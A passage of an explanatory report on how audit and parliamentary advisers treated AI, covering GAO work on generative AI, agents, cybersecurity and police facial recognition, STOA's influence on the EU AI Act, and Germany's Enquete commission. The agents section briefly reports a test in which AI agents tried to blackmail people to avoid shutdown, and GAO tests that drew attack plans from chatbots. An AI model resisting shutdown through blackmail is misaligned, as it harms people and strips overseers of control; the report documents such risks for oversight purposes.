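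The GAO checked the inventories for duplicates and missing entries and asked the agencies to confirm which uses were generative. It judged the data reliable enough for a general overview. It noted that clearer reporting rules had lowered the 2024 totals at the Department of Energy and NASA, so the two years are not strictly comparable. Still, changes in reporting can't easily explain a nearly ninefold rise. The rise was also the first substantial finding in the series that did not depend on developers' statements.

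Officials at ten of the 12 agencies said that existing federal policy, for example on data privacy, could hinder their use of generative AI. Others mentioned shortages of money and technical resources. Officials at four agencies said the technology was changing so quickly that it was hard to write rules for it. Federal policy was also changing quickly. In January 2025, the president revoked the October 2023 executive order, which the GAO had used three months earlier to identify good practice. In April, the budget office told agencies to write their own policies on acceptable use of generative AI.

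### Agents and competitiveness, 2025 and 2026

In its September 2025 *Science & Tech Spotlight* on AI agents, the GAO considered agents still limited to particular purposes, such as software development, customer service and self-driving vehicles. It cited a study in which the best agent completed only about 30 percent of software development tasks on its own. That figure is now badly out of date, since by late 2026 agents often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

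Its concerns about oversight have held up better. It warned that an agent may misunderstand what its user wants, or take unethical actions to achieve a goal, and mentioned a test in which AI agents tried to blackmail people to avoid being shut down. It also said that many existing tests are unsuitable for agents because they ignore how an agent interacts with other systems. A model could do well on exam questions and still cause trouble once it has access to a company's email and accounts. As in 2023, the GAO ended with questions, this time about how to evaluate agents before use and monitor them afterwards. The GAO's December 2025 *Science & Tech Spotlight* on malicious use concluded that no current generative AI system is immune to misuse, even with safeguards.

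The next report addressed a different worry, that the United States might fall behind other countries. In May 2026 the GAO published a framework for assessing US competitiveness in AI in general, meaning how well the country develops or deploys it compared with others. The GAO reviewed the literature and interviewed, surveyed and met experts, then sorted the relevant factors into four "pillars": science and technology, human capital, governance, and the economy.

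Analysts using the framework first choose the outcomes they care about, such as influence over global technical standards. They then select indicators, analyse the data and develop policy options. The GAO did not use the framework to say whether the United States was ahead. It acknowledged that the number of factors makes it difficult to decide which matter most, and it left that choice to the analysts. Two teams could therefore follow the same four steps and reach different rankings, and they probably will if one measures private investment and the other measures how widely hospitals or small businesses use AI.

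The framework includes risks such as job losses and higher energy consumption among the things a country should consider in order to be competitive. This is a narrower role than in the April 2025 report, which was about such risks.

### Testing and cybersecurity, November 2026

Gliha and Freeman reported in *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report* (2026) that the GAO tested four widely used chatbots undercover and obtained viable plans for attacks. The GAO published these findings on November 18, 2026. Two years earlier, it had listed developers' safety practices without checking whether they worked. Outside tests don't require companies to open their records, so the GAO can gather evidence without relying on developers' cooperation.

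The GAO used a different approach for its assessment of AI and cybersecurity, published two days later. It relied on literature, interviews and a meeting of experts from government, industry and universities. The team asked how AI helps attackers, how it helps defenders, what difficulties defenders have with it, and what policymakers could do. The assessment's two featured examples of AI-assisted attacks, both from 2026, came from industry reports.

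The GAO found that AI makes cyberattacks faster, more precise and larger in scale, and that attackers had begun using AI agents to carry out several stages of an attack with very little human involvement. Defenders can also use generative AI to look for weaknesses in source code and to sort through large amounts of network data quickly. The GAO did not say which side gains more.

Defenders struggled with poor data, high costs, a shortage of people with AI skills, and inconsistent regulation. There are also no widely accepted criteria for evaluating how good generative AI is at attack or defence. The GAO grouped its 16 policy options under four goals.

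| Policy goal | Options |
|---|---|
| Address gaps in cybersecurity guidance and practices | Harmonise requirements; share threat information better; close gaps in dealing with AI-related privacy risks; apply basic security practices more consistently |
| Address research gaps | Study how to adopt AI safely for cybersecurity; improve ways of identifying and managing AI agents; expand AI testing environments |
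| Govern AI tools throughout their lifecycle | Keep a predictable fallback for critical functions; require human authorisation for consequential actions; buy AI products according to risk; validate tools' output before and during use; check that tools add value; give a senior official responsibility for privacy risks; restrict autonomous and unpredictable AI in consequential functions until it is certified |
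| Enhance the workforce | Maintain current cybersecurity skills; build AI expertise |

Several of these are stricter than anything in the April 2025 summary, where the GAO's examples were mostly about encouragement and voluntary standards. Requiring a person to authorise an action, or keeping a system out of important work until someone has certified it, would limit what organisations may do with AI.

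The stricter options have drawbacks that follow from the GAO's findings. If attackers use agents that work with minimal human input, defenders who must wait for a person's approval may respond too late. Certification has a more basic problem, because it requires an agreed test and the GAO found that none exists for generative AI in cybersecurity. A government that wanted to certify these tools would probably have to start with a more modest option, expanding the places where people can test them.

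## What did the GAO find about police use of facial recognition?

The GAO had better evidence on facial recognition than on generative AI because many of the users are federal police forces, whose records it has a legal right to see. In three audits between 2016 and 2023, it found that these forces often knew little about how accurate their face searches were, or even which systems their staff were using.

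### How a face search goes wrong

A facial recognition program turns photos of faces into sets of numbers and calculates how similar the sets are. One-to-one verification compares two photos to check that a person is who they claim to be, as when someone unlocks a phone. Police look for suspects with one-to-many searches, which compare a photo of an unknown person, such as a still from a security camera, with every photo in a database.

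Facial recognition programs can make two kinds of error: they can match photos of two different people (a false match) or fail to match two photos of the same person (a false non-match). Whoever sets up the system decides how similar two photos must be to count as a match, and a stricter setting produces fewer false matches but more false non-matches.

A low error rate can still produce many false matches in a large database. Suppose a program wrongly matches two strangers once in every 100,000 comparisons. That is good enough for a phone, since a thief would have a 1 in 100,000 chance of unlocking it. But comparing one photo with 30 million others would produce about 300 false matches (30,000,000 ÷ 100,000). Police would have one right candidate among these if the database also contains a photo of the suspect and the program finds it, and none if the suspect isn't in the database.

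### The FBI's photo database, 2016

The GAO's *Face Recognition Technology* (2016) was an audit of a search service that the FBI runs for its own agents and for state and local police. The database held about 30 million photos of 16.9 million people, and over 80 percent of the photos came from arrests and other criminal cases. An officer who submitted a photo got back a ranked list of 2 to 50 candidates. The system always returned the number of candidates requested, even if nobody in the database looked much like the suspect.

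A separate FBI unit of 29 specialists could also search other agencies' photos, or ask those agencies to search them. These and the FBI's own photos totalled more than 411 million, including driver's licence photos from 16 states. The specialists checked the results and forwarded at most one or two possible matches.

The GAO examined the FBI's accuracy tests rather than running its own. The FBI had used a test database of 926,000 photos. When the right person was in the database, they appeared somewhere in a list of 50 in 86 percent of searches, against a target of 85 percent. The FBI had not tested shorter lists, which would probably leave out the right person more often. The real database was also about 32 times as large as the test one. At the error rate in the example above, a search of the test database would produce about nine false matches instead of 300.

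The FBI had not measured false matches. It had originally set a requirement for them but later decided that the requirement was irrelevant. The Justice Department, which oversees the FBI, argued that the system could not produce false matches because it supplied leads for people to check, not identifications. The GAO replied that an accuracy figure is incomplete without the rates of both false matches and missed matches, and that bad leads waste investigators' time and may put innocent people under suspicion. The department was partly right, because a system that always returns 50 photos will nearly always return at least 49 wrong ones, however good it is, but calling a match a lead makes little difference to someone whom police question by mistake.

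The GAO and the department also disagreed about other agencies' databases. Officials in Michigan and Texas told the GAO that the FBI had never asked how accurate their systems were. The department said that it had no authority to set standards for them, that its specialists reviewed the results, and that any database was worth searching regardless of its accuracy. The GAO accepted that the department lacked this authority, but noted that although specialists can reject a wrong candidate, they can't spot a suspect the system failed to return.

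The GAO also found that the FBI had not updated its 2008 privacy assessment before states began searching its facial recognition system in December 2011. States had run more than 20,000 searches by the end of 2015. The Justice Department said it had revised its privacy documents as the system developed. The GAO replied that the public could not see unpublished drafts.

The department agreed with one of the six recommendations, partly agreed with two and rejected three. It still rejected three in March 2017, according to the GAO's *Face Recognition Technology* (2017). Two years later the FBI had not followed any of the six, according to Biometric Update's *FBI not following GAO recommendations for face biometrics*, which cited a letter from the head of the GAO to the attorney general.

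### Systems that headquarters didn't know about, 2021

By 2021 officers could search for faces without their agency owning a system. Clearview AI, a private company, offered searches of about 3 billion photos gathered from the internet. For *Facial Recognition Technology* (2021), the GAO sent a questionnaire to 42 federal agencies that employ law enforcement officers. All 42 answered, and the GAO then conducted interviews and checked contracts and privacy documents.

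Twenty agencies owned or used facial recognition, and 14 of them used it in criminal investigations. All 14 had used systems belonging to state or local governments, companies or other outside bodies. Thirteen did not have complete, up-to-date information on which outside systems their staff used. The fourteenth, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), was still setting up a way to track those systems.

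One agency told the GAO that its employees did not use outside systems, then polled them and learned that they had run more than 1,000 searches. Another had to ask field staff to answer from memory. The GAO's own figures are open to the same errors, because agencies can't accurately report searches they didn't record. The GAO tried to reduce the problem by asking about outside systems over two years instead of five, but actual use may well have been higher.

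In 2019 NIST reported that the accuracy of the programs it tested varied widely by race or country of origin, sex and age, but for a few of the one-to-many programs it could detect no difference in false matches between groups. An agency that doesn't know which program its officers use can't tell whether that program is less accurate for some groups.

The GAO recommended that each of the 13 agencies track the outside systems that its staff use and then assess the risks. The agencies generally agreed. The Treasury said that criminal investigators at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) already had ways to track these systems, but the GAO replied that the investigators had told it they didn't track the systems because they didn't own them. The Postal Service said it needed to track only the systems missing from its existing records. The GAO kept its recommendation unchanged because those records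 were incomplete.

### Searches without required training, 2023

The GAO's *Facial Recognition Services* (2023) examines seven agencies in the Justice and Homeland Security departments, chosen because they had reported using the most systems. It covers their use, from October 2019 to March 2022, of four services run by companies or nonprofit organisations.

The six agencies with figures had run about 63,000 searches, or 69 a day. This is an undercount because the FBI's records were incomplete and Customs and Border Protection had none. Agencies ran about 60,000 of these searches while requiring no training in facial recognition.

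Some agencies offered optional courses, so trained staff may have run some of the 60,000 searches. The GAO got more exact figures from training records at two agencies. At the FBI, only 10 of the 196 staff who had used Clearview AI had completed training. FBI officials had told the bureau's AI ethics council that staff in one unit had to take a course, but the FBI only recommended it. Homeland Security Investigations, a branch of ICE, did require training from March 2021, but 15 of 106 users ran searches before completing it. They accounted for 569 of the 2,689 searches, or 21 percent, and officials said they hadn't known of any such users.

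Staff at three other agencies, including the Secret Service, had signed up for free trials of these services, so headquarters did not know they were using them. They ran about 7,700 searches in total. The agencies told staff to stop once they found out.

The GAO also described cases in which the searches helped. In one, agents investigating the burning of a police vehicle in Philadelphia searched for a face from video footage and found a possible match on social media. The profile listed a phone number, so they got a warrant for the phone's location records, which placed the suspect at the scene. The suspect later confessed. The agents treated the match as a lead and looked for other evidence, as the FBI says its own agents must.

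The GAO did not evaluate the quality of the training courses because there are no national standards for them. It found that only three of the seven agencies had civil rights policies or guidance specific to facial recognition. The agencies agreed with all ten of its recommendations. The Justice Department had been working on a department-wide policy, but it was delayed partly by funding problems, according to Axios' *Feds need rules for using facial recognition tech* (2023).

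### What agencies have done since

The GAO's tracking pages, with notes as recent as March 2026, show that agencies have carried out 30 of the 42 recommendations from the three audits.

| Audit | Recommendations | Implemented | Closed as no longer valid | Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FBI photo database, 2016 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Survey of 42 agencies, 2021 | 26 | 17 | 4 | 5 |
| Training and privacy, 2023 | 10 | 7 | 0 | 3 |

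In 2016 the GAO recommended that the FBI test its facial recognition system with candidate lists of every length and identify the false match rate. A research centre reported in December 2017 that the system met its detection target for every length from 2 to 50, but the centre did not measure the false match rate. The GAO still closed the recommendation as implemented, partly because people review the candidates, an argument the department had originally made.

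The evidence on two other recommendations was also thin. The FBI now checks its system by repeating the same searches at different times and comparing the results, but this wouldn't reveal errors the system makes every time. The FBI also surveyed 21 state agencies to find out whether their systems were accurate enough. Thirteen replied, and none raised concerns about accuracy.

The GAO closed four of its 2021 recommendations because the agencies involved, including the Capitol Police and IRS investigators, had stopped using outside systems and had no plans to resume. The FBI carried out both recommendations made to it, but did not supply its risk assessments until June 2025. Five recommendations remain open. Four are for the Drug Enforcement Administration and the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives. An interim Justice Department policy from December 2023 required both agencies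 to track outside systems, but the department put the final policy on hold, and neither agency has a tracking system. The fifth is that the State Department's security service assess risks.

The 2023 audit led the FBI to require training from December 2023 and Homeland Security Investigations to set up, by June 2024, an annual check to confirm that only trained staff have accounts. The GAO also counts its recommendation that the Justice Department plan a facial recognition policy as implemented, based on the same interim policy. Customs and Border Protection was supposed to find out how often its staff used these services. It instead let both subscriptions lapse and introduced a training course, which the GAO accepted. The three open recommendations concern unfinished privacy work, two at the Justice Department and one at Homeland Security. The Justice Department has not given a date for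 finishing its part.

*Facial Recognition Technology* (2024), the GAO's March testimony on civil rights and training, drew on the 2023 audit rather than a new review of searches.

### The technology assessment of forensic algorithms

A week after releasing the 2021 survey, the GAO published *Forensic Technology* (2021), a technology assessment of programs that compare fingerprints, faces and DNA. The team used the GAO's usual method for assessments, including a meeting of 16 experts.

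The GAO found that face recognition programs can search large databases faster than human analysts and can be more accurate. Their accuracy depends on image quality, database size and the person's demographic group. People can also introduce errors, and agencies have trouble testing and buying the most accurate programs. In January 2024 the GAO told the Senate that experts say the best programs offer significant benefits when combined with human analysts.

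Unlike the audits, which made recommendations, the assessment offered policy options. Policymakers could support more training, standards for appropriate use, or more openness about how well the programs perform. The GAO gave drawbacks for each option. For example, it may be unclear who should set training standards, local police may not want to follow national rules, and developers may refuse to disclose how they trained and tested their programs.

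The experts could explain in 2021 why training would help, and the GAO listed it as an option two years before the 2023 audit. But they could hardly have known that 186 of the 196 FBI staff using Clearview AI had not completed any training, or that officers elsewhere were using free trials without their headquarters' knowledge. Some agencies did not know such things about themselves until the GAO asked. The audits showed that many agencies could not have applied a standard because they didn't know which programs their officers used. A legislator who read only the assessment might reasonably have missed this more basic problem and concluded that the main task was to choose better programs and write better standards.

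In its audits, the GAO examined accuracy tests, record-keeping, training and privacy, but it did not set out to count how often a face search led federal officers to the wrong person.

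## Did the European Parliament's STOA studies shape the AI Act?

The GAO tracks what agencies do with its recommendations, but no one tracks what happens to STOA's policy options. Judging whether STOA influenced the EU's AI Act therefore requires comparing its studies with the dates and wording of later official texts. The comparison shows that STOA clearly influenced what the European Parliament asked for in 2019, but its influence on the Act itself is much harder to find and was probably small.

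### The main studies

- Cyber-physical systems (2016): researchers considered how robots and similar machines might affect areas such as health care, farming and the lives of disabled people, and which EU laws might need revising.
- Algorithmic decisions (March 2019): Castelluccia and Le Métayer, in *Understanding algorithmic decision-making*, reviewed the risks of using algorithms to make decisions about people. They wanted supervisory authorities to have the right to examine a system's source code and, if necessary, its training data.
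- Accountability and transparency (April 2019): STOA's *A governance framework for algorithmic accountability and transparency* (2019), by Ansgar Koene and colleagues, proposed impact assessments, a new regulator, protection for whistleblowers and an international forum.
- AI ethics (March 2020): researchers surveyed the ethical problems of AI and what governments and professional bodies were doing about them.
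- Data protection law and AI (June 2020): the legal scholar Giovanni Sartor concluded that EU data protection law could cope with AI without major changes, but that organisations needed clearer guidance on how to apply it.
- Deepfakes (July 2021): van Huijstee, van Boheemen and colleagues (2021), in *Tackling deepfakes in European policy*, reviewed the literature, interviewed nine experts and set out options for each stage in the life of a deepfake, from the software that makes it to the people who watch it.
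- Datasets (July 2022): STOA's *Auditing the quality of datasets used in algorithmic decision-making systems* (2022) was about how bias gets into AI through data, and what the law could do about it.

Since the Act passed, STOA has described its aim as improving discussion while the EU tries to influence global AI standards.

### From robots to the AI Act

The European Parliament can ask for a law, but normally only the European Commission can propose one. In February 2017 Parliament asked the Commission to propose civil law rules for robots, including rules on who pays when a robot causes damage. Parliament listed the 2016 STOA study among the documents it had taken into account.

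Two years later, Parliament adopted a resolution on industrial policy for AI by 572 votes to 54, with 45 abstentions. It was not yet asking for anything like the AI Act. According to Parliament's official summary, *Comprehensive European industrial policy on artificial intelligence and robotics*, members thought any comprehensive AI law "should be approached with caution" because rules for each sector might work better.

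In February 2020, Parliament adopted a resolution on automated decisions. Eurosmart's *AI* reported that three members of the Legal Affairs Committee were preparing texts on liability, ethics and intellectual property, and Parliament adopted all three that October. The ethics text included a draft regulation for high-risk AI. Its list of sources included several STOA publications, among them the governance framework, the ethics study and a 2018 collection of essays on whether to fear AI. The list shows that the drafters knew of these publications, but not that they used them.

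The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The proposal would have banned a few uses of AI, put heavy duties on "high-risk" ones, required disclosure for some others, including deepfakes, and added no duties for the rest. In June 2023 Parliament adopted its own position, which added duties for general-purpose models. Parliament and the member states reached a deal that December, and the Act entered into force in August 2024.

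The AI Act's rules apply in stages. The bans began in February 2025 and the duties for general-purpose models in August 2025. Most of the other rules were due in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules, which include those on impact assessment and data quality. These would instead apply from December 2027 for most uses and from August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Simplifying European AI Regulation* describes the wider argument over the EU's digital laws as highly political.

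### Algorithmic impact assessment

An organisation carries out an algorithmic impact assessment before it uses a system, to work out how the system might harm people. In the version that Koene and colleagues recommended, a public authority would first publish its definition of an algorithmic system, so that people could see which ones it planned to assess. For each system it would then:

1. disclose what the system is for
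2. assess it for errors, bias and harm to the people affected
3. plan how outside researchers could study it once it was in use
4. invite comments from the public
5. publish the final assessment, and repeat the exercise regularly

People could challenge an authority that ignored the problems they had raised.

The researchers thought this would be too much to ask of most companies, so they proposed it only for private systems that could do severe and irreversible harm. For medium risks, a company would accept strict liability, meaning it would pay for damage even if it had not been careless, and could reduce this liability by having the system certified. A new regulator would decide which group each system belonged in.

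The researchers presented their work to members on October 25, 2018, according to UnBias' *Presentation of "a governance framework for algorithmic accountability and transparency"* (2018). In February 2019, two months before STOA published the study, the European Parliament (2019) called on the Commission and member states to consider a European agency for AI and algorithmic decisions. Its list of the agency's tasks matches the study's almost word for word. The tasks include drawing up a risk matrix, advising other regulators, and approving or rejecting high-risk uses based on their impact assessments.

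The resolution came out before the study, but one phrase makes it very unlikely that the researchers copied from it. The resolution says that assessments for companies could follow a process similar to "the one proposed for the public sector", yet it contains no such process. The study sets one out in the pages before the matching passage. Someone evidently copied the passage from a draft of the study without noticing that it referred to those pages.

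The companion study may also have had an influence. Parliament stated that transparency does not guarantee fairness, and that accountability, through impact assessments, audits and certification, is therefore essential. Castelluccia and Le Métayer had reasoned similarly. They accepted that accountability offers no absolute guarantee either, but, as STOA (2019) summarised their view, rigorous certification and regular audits can reveal problems.

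Parliament went further than the researchers on one point. It wanted an impact assessment before anyone used an algorithm to make decisions, unless the system clearly had no significant effect on people's lives. This requirement would have covered many of the companies that Koene and colleagues wanted to spare.

These ideas predated STOA's work. Two of its researchers worked at the AI Now Institute in New York, which had published a similar scheme for public agencies in 2018, and Parliament had already suggested a European agency for robotics and AI in 2017. But a large part of STOA's job is to bring good ideas from elsewhere to members' attention, and here it succeeded. It probably helped that the researchers wrote firm recommendations, which are easier to copy into a resolution than a list of options.

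After 2019 the evidence of STOA's influence is weaker. STOA continued to promote impact assessments. Karapiperis (2020), in *Algorithmic decision-making*, presented a framework for them as a policy option at an event in the Parliament. The Commission's 2021 proposal, however, placed most of the duties on the companies that supply high-risk AI. They would have to manage its risks, but a welfare office that bought such a system would not have to assess how it might affect claimants.

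Parliament added that duty in June 2023 under the name "fundamental rights impact assessment". The final Act keeps it mainly for public bodies, companies that provide public services, and firms that use AI to judge people's creditworthiness or price their life and health insurance. This is fairly close to what Koene and colleagues proposed, since they also put the public sector first. But the Act leaves out their proposals for researcher access, a compulsory public comment period and a right to challenge the result, which would have given outsiders some power.

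By 2023 members could have got the idea of fundamental rights impact assessments from several other sources. The Commission's expert group on AI recommended them in April 2019, the same month that STOA's study appeared. EU data protection law had required a similar exercise for risky uses of personal data since 2018. More than 100 civil society organisations asked for the assessments to be made mandatory in a joint statement in November 2021. Parliament used STOA's early study, but it might well have added the requirement without it.

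### Labelling deepfakes

Parliament and the Commission had both called for deepfakes to be labelled before van Huijstee and colleagues finished their study in July 2021. Parliament's February 2019 resolution asked the Commission to require anyone who produces a deepfake to state that it is not original, and the Commission included such a duty in its April 2021 proposal for the AI Act. The study describes both texts, so it can't have given either institution the idea. *Fighting abusive deepfakes* (2021), an article from the European Science-Media Hub, which STOA oversees, said the findings "directly support" the EU's forthcoming Digital Services Act. They may well have supported it, but the Commission had already proposed that law in December 2020.

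The study could still have influenced the details, because it contains a careful critique of the Commission's draft. The draft put the duty to label entirely on the person who made the deepfake and did not require the company that supplied the software to help. It did not explain what a label should look like, and its exceptions for art, science and free expression were so broad that many deepfakes might never carry one. People who make deepfakes to hurt someone usually do so anonymously and won't label them anyway. This last problem is the most serious, since according to research the study cites, over 95 percent of deepfakes were pornographic, and nearly all of those made without consent seemed to target women.

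The researchers suggested several options, including requiring software companies to build in labelling, standardising the labels, narrowing the exceptions, classing deepfake technology as high-risk and banning some uses. They did not favour any option over the others.

The best evidence that someone in Parliament read the study is the definition of deepfakes in Parliament's June 2023 position. The study defined deepfakes as realistic fake media showing people who appear to say or do things they never did, made with AI techniques "including machine learning and deep learning". Parliament used nearly the same terms, including the mention of machine learning and deep learning. The Commission's earlier version had also covered objects, places and events, and the final Act went back to that broader wording. A fake video of an explosion at an empty power station therefore counts as a deepfake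 under the Act, but would not have counted under STOA's definition.

Two other changes match the study's options. Companies that supply generative AI must now mark its output so that software can recognise it as artificial. Artists and satirists, who were largely exempt in the Commission's draft, must disclose that a work contains a deepfake, but can do so in a way that doesn't spoil the work. STOA's researchers had both ideas before they became law. But by the time of the final negotiations, convincing image generators were in wide use and leading AI companies had promised the White House that they would develop watermarks, so negotiators probably didn't need a two-year-old study to think of marking AI images. They also didn't class deepfake technology as high-risk.

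### Data quality

STOA's claim to have influenced the rules on data is the weakest of the three. Parliament had warned in a March 2017 resolution on big data that poor data could lead to biased algorithms. In February 2019 it called for training on "representative samples of high-quality data" and for regular testing. The Commission's expert group made data quality one of its concerns that April, and the Commission listed training data among possible legal requirements in a policy paper in February 2020. Its 2021 proposal then required the data behind high-risk systems to be relevant, representative, free of errors and complete.

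STOA published its study of datasets 15 months after that, in 2022. One of the study's options is to make sure that data are "sufficiently relevant, representative, error-free and complete" for a system's purpose. Although Parliament had borrowed STOA's wording in 2019, STOA's researchers took this phrase almost word for word from the preamble to the Commission's proposal.

The researchers added that no one can judge whether a dataset is fair without knowing its purpose. Data only about women are fine for a tool that deals with cervical cancer, but not for one that allocates hospital beds. They therefore thought a dataset's certificate should describe its contents rather than declare it unbiased. They also found a gap in EU anti-discrimination rules, which do not stop a company from using AI to charge people more because they live in the countryside. They doubted that letting suppliers certify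 their own systems, as the Commission generally preferred, would work well. They wanted people affected by an AI decision to have rights to information about the data behind it.

Not much of this is in the Act. It does not require certificates for datasets. People can ask for an explanation of some decisions that high-risk AI helped to make, but this doesn't entitle them to learn what was in the training data. The main change to the Commission's wording loosened the requirements for data, which now need to be free of errors and complete only "to the best extent possible". This is a sensible concession because hardly any large dataset is free of errors. The study's first option was to pass no new law on bias and instead sort out the overlaps between existing and planned laws, so the study did not call for big changes either.

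### STOA's account and its rivals

*STOA's key work on artificial intelligence*, a page by the European Science-Media Hub, says STOA was "feeding the discussions" in Parliament that led to the AI Act. This is fair, because members heard from STOA's researchers, listed its studies in a resolution and copied from at least one of them. The page also calls STOA's work "fundamental" in preparing Parliament's discussions of five other laws, including the Cyber Resilience Act and the Digital Markets Act, but gives no evidence for this.

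The work of the Commission's own advisers explains the Act's basic design much better than STOA's studies do, because no STOA study is linked as directly to the text. The Commission's expert group had 52 members from universities, companies and civil society. Its 2019 guidelines set out seven requirements for trustworthy AI, including human oversight, technical robustness, transparency and good data governance. The Commission turned most of these into possible legal duties in its 2020 policy paper and into draft law in 2021. It also held a public consultation and published its own impact assessment.

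Parliament also had research from sources other than STOA. Another unit of its research service estimated what the EU would gain from common rules on AI ethics, and the October 2020 resolution on ethics lists that work alongside STOA's.

The arrival of ChatGPT in November 2022 best explains why the Act covers general-purpose models as it does. STOA's earlier studies were mostly about systems that make decisions, the data behind them, and deepfakes. Palaskas's ongoing study, *General-Purpose AI regulation*, uses documents, a survey and interviews to examine Parliament's part in these rules. Its preliminary findings are that Parliament succeeded in getting general-purpose AI defined and regulated, and that it drew on civil society groups and its own earlier resolutions about digital ethics. Some of STOA's influence may have come through those resolutions, which others also influenced.

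Lobbying helps to explain what the negotiators took out. Corporate Europe Observatory (2024) reports that 78 percent of senior Commission officials' meetings on AI in 2023 were with corporate interests. The German company Aleph Alpha had 12 meetings with ministers and state secretaries in Berlin between June and November that year. France, Germany and Italy then pressed for lighter rules, and the final deal dropped most of the duties that Parliament had wanted for general-purpose models, including checks on fundamental rights. Corporate Europe Observatory campaigns against corporate influence in the EU, so it isn't a neutral source, and meetings don't prove influence. But the governments' position was close to what the companies had asked for, and the companies had far more contact with decision-makers than STOA's contractors did.

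### What members said about AI

Two academic studies examined how members talked about AI while the Act was being developed. Neither was designed to measure STOA's influence, but both are relevant to it.

In *Navigating the AI frontier*, Chiappetta (2023) analysed the transcripts of two hearings of Parliament's special committee on AI, one on data in September 2021 and one on bias that November. The hearings lasted 3.3 hours in total and involved 24 members. Chiappetta sorted 42 of their statements by theme and examined the assumptions behind their language. Members generally distrusted AI, knew that it could discriminate and wanted to regulate it. Several could explain where bias comes from. One noted that even representative data can reproduce racism and sexism, and another that a well-tested system may still prove biased in use. But the members had not settled what "fair" should mean or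 who should be responsible for an AI system's mistakes.

Chiappetta concludes that members' understanding of AI was limited and that some thought it was sentient. The second claim is not convincing. One of the main examples is a member who asked whether AI could now create its own selection criteria, and so produce a bias of its own. The question is reasonable, because machine learning models do find criteria that no programmer chose. Chiappetta acknowledges that members' questions may reflect their party's line more than their own knowledge. Two hearings are also a small sample.

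Committee members did not at first treat bias as a central topic, but they gave it a separate hearing after experts raised it, so outside advice could change what the committee discussed. The experts at the committee's hearings were academics, heads of campaign groups and industry representatives, so STOA was competing with many other advisers for members' attention.

The second study, by Anne Goldmann and Sandra Plümer, covers parliamentary documents from 2020 to 2024. They looked at the stories Parliament told about AI, including who the heroes were, who would benefit and what had to be done. According to CAIS's *How the European Parliament discussed Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a summary from the research institute where Goldmann works, these stories hardly changed, even after ChatGPT's release. Parliament presented AI throughout as a technology with great potential that governments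 could control if they coordinated their rules.

ChatGPT thus seems to have changed what Parliament wanted to regulate, but not its approach to regulation. If that approach was already settled by 2020, the deepfake and dataset studies came too late to shape it. The 2019 studies were early enough that they could have influenced it, but so were the guidelines from the Commission's expert group.

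## What did the German Bundestag's advisers conclude about AI?

The German Bundestag has taken advice on AI from two sources. From 2018 to 2020, an Enquete commission of Bundestag members and outside experts studied the subject and wrote a report that the parties had to negotiate. Meanwhile TAB, the Bundestag's technology assessment office, had researchers write papers that no party had to agree with. The commission showed more clearly which policies had broad support, but TAB responded much faster when the technology changed.

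### The Enquete commission

The Bundestag set up the commission on June 26, 2018, with 19 members of parliament and 19 experts. The politicians came from every party group and the experts from business, science and society, according to Andreas Steier, a Christian Democrat on the commission. Six project groups did much of the work. Five covered business, government, health, mobility and the media, and the sixth covered employment, education and research.

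The final report came out on October 28, 2020, as Bundestag document (Drucksache) 19/23700. Schröder and Röspel (2020), a trade unionist and a Social Democrat who both served on the commission, counted 94 meetings, about 800 pages, 71 dissenting opinions and 6 replies to them. They thought hardly anyone could keep track of it all, so they published a selection of passages for trade unionists.

The commission's guiding idea was "human-centred AI". According to the Bundestag's official summary (2020), this means that AI should serve people's well-being and dignity, and preserve or even strengthen their control over their own lives. The commission also argued that people will trust such AI and therefore use it, which will make "AI made in Europe" a commercial success.

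Almost any party could support this idea, since members who cared most about growth could treat ethics as a way to win customers and those who cared most about employees could treat it as a reason for new rights. But the idea doesn't help much when these aims conflict, such as when a company could make more money by using AI to watch its staff more closely.

### Regulation and liability

The commission wanted uniform European rules, with special requirements only for high-risk uses, so that AI as a whole would not come under suspicion. Where AI added new risks in a sector, lawmakers would extend that sector's existing rules. The authorities that already supervised the sector would enforce them, since they knew it best.

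The Bundestag's advisers could not agree on how to decide which uses of AI were high-risk. Germany's Data Ethics Commission, which advised the government, had recommended sorting AI systems into risk classes in advance. The Bundestag's summary records only that this was controversial. Six months later the European Commission proposed the AI Act, which sorts uses of AI by risk in advance. The German parties have remained divided over how to apply the Act. When a Bundestag committee considered the German law implementing it, the Christian Democrats and Social Democrats voted for the law, the AfD and the Greens voted against, and the Left abstained.

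On liability, the commission concluded that existing law was basically suited to compensating people harmed by AI and that new rules were not urgently needed. However, it wanted technical standards to make AI systems' processes traceable, so that people could prove what had gone wrong. Traceability matters because someone injured by a faulty product normally has to prove the fault. In 2024 the EU extended its product liability law to software and allowed courts to presume a defect when the technology makes proof too difficult. The commission was therefore right that the general system could stay, but it probably underestimated the problem of proof.

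### Decisions by public authorities

The commission concluded that public authorities can't use neural networks for discretionary decisions as long as the networks remain black boxes. The German constitution gives people the right to challenge the state's actions in court. When the law leaves an official some discretion, a court can review the decision only if it knows the main considerations behind it, and neural networks don't reveal these.

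Under German law, an authority may fully automate a decision only if a statute explicitly allows it and the law dictates the outcome once certain conditions are met. A computer could therefore grant a fixed payment to everyone over a certain age, but not decide who deserves help because of unusual hardship.

The law did not cover cases in which AI only advises an official. The commission argued that whether such use needs its own legal basis depends partly on how often officials follow the recommendation. If they nearly always do, the program effectively restricts their freedom to decide. No one knew how often officials disagreed with AI recommendations, so the commission called for research. It also wanted both the program's result and the official's final decision to be checked regularly for discrimination in sensitive areas such as social benefits.

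### Work, health and research

The Bundestag's *Projektgruppe „KI und Arbeit, Bildung, Forschung“* (2020) reported that only 6 percent of German companies used AI in 2020, while 22 percent were testing it or planning to. The commission wanted people to keep making decisions about staff, such as whom to hire. It also wanted to update co-determination, the German system that gives employees' representatives a say in how companies are run. The representatives would have a say in how an AI system develops after its introduction, since a system that keeps learning may later behave differently from the one they approved.

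In health care, the commission saw uses for AI in early diagnosis, personalised treatment and nursing, but many of its recommendations were about data. It recommended letting patients release their data voluntarily and in stages, and change their minds later. It also recommended a national register, or a group of registers, to make health data easier to use, and called on Germany to harmonise its data protection rules for health quickly.

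The commission thought that German AI research had an excellent reputation in many areas but lagged well behind at the cutting edge, partly because of pay and the difficulty of attracting and keeping foreign researchers. It called for "far more resources" (its summary gives no figure) and for publicly funded "moonshot" projects on problems such as climate change.

### What negotiation did to the text

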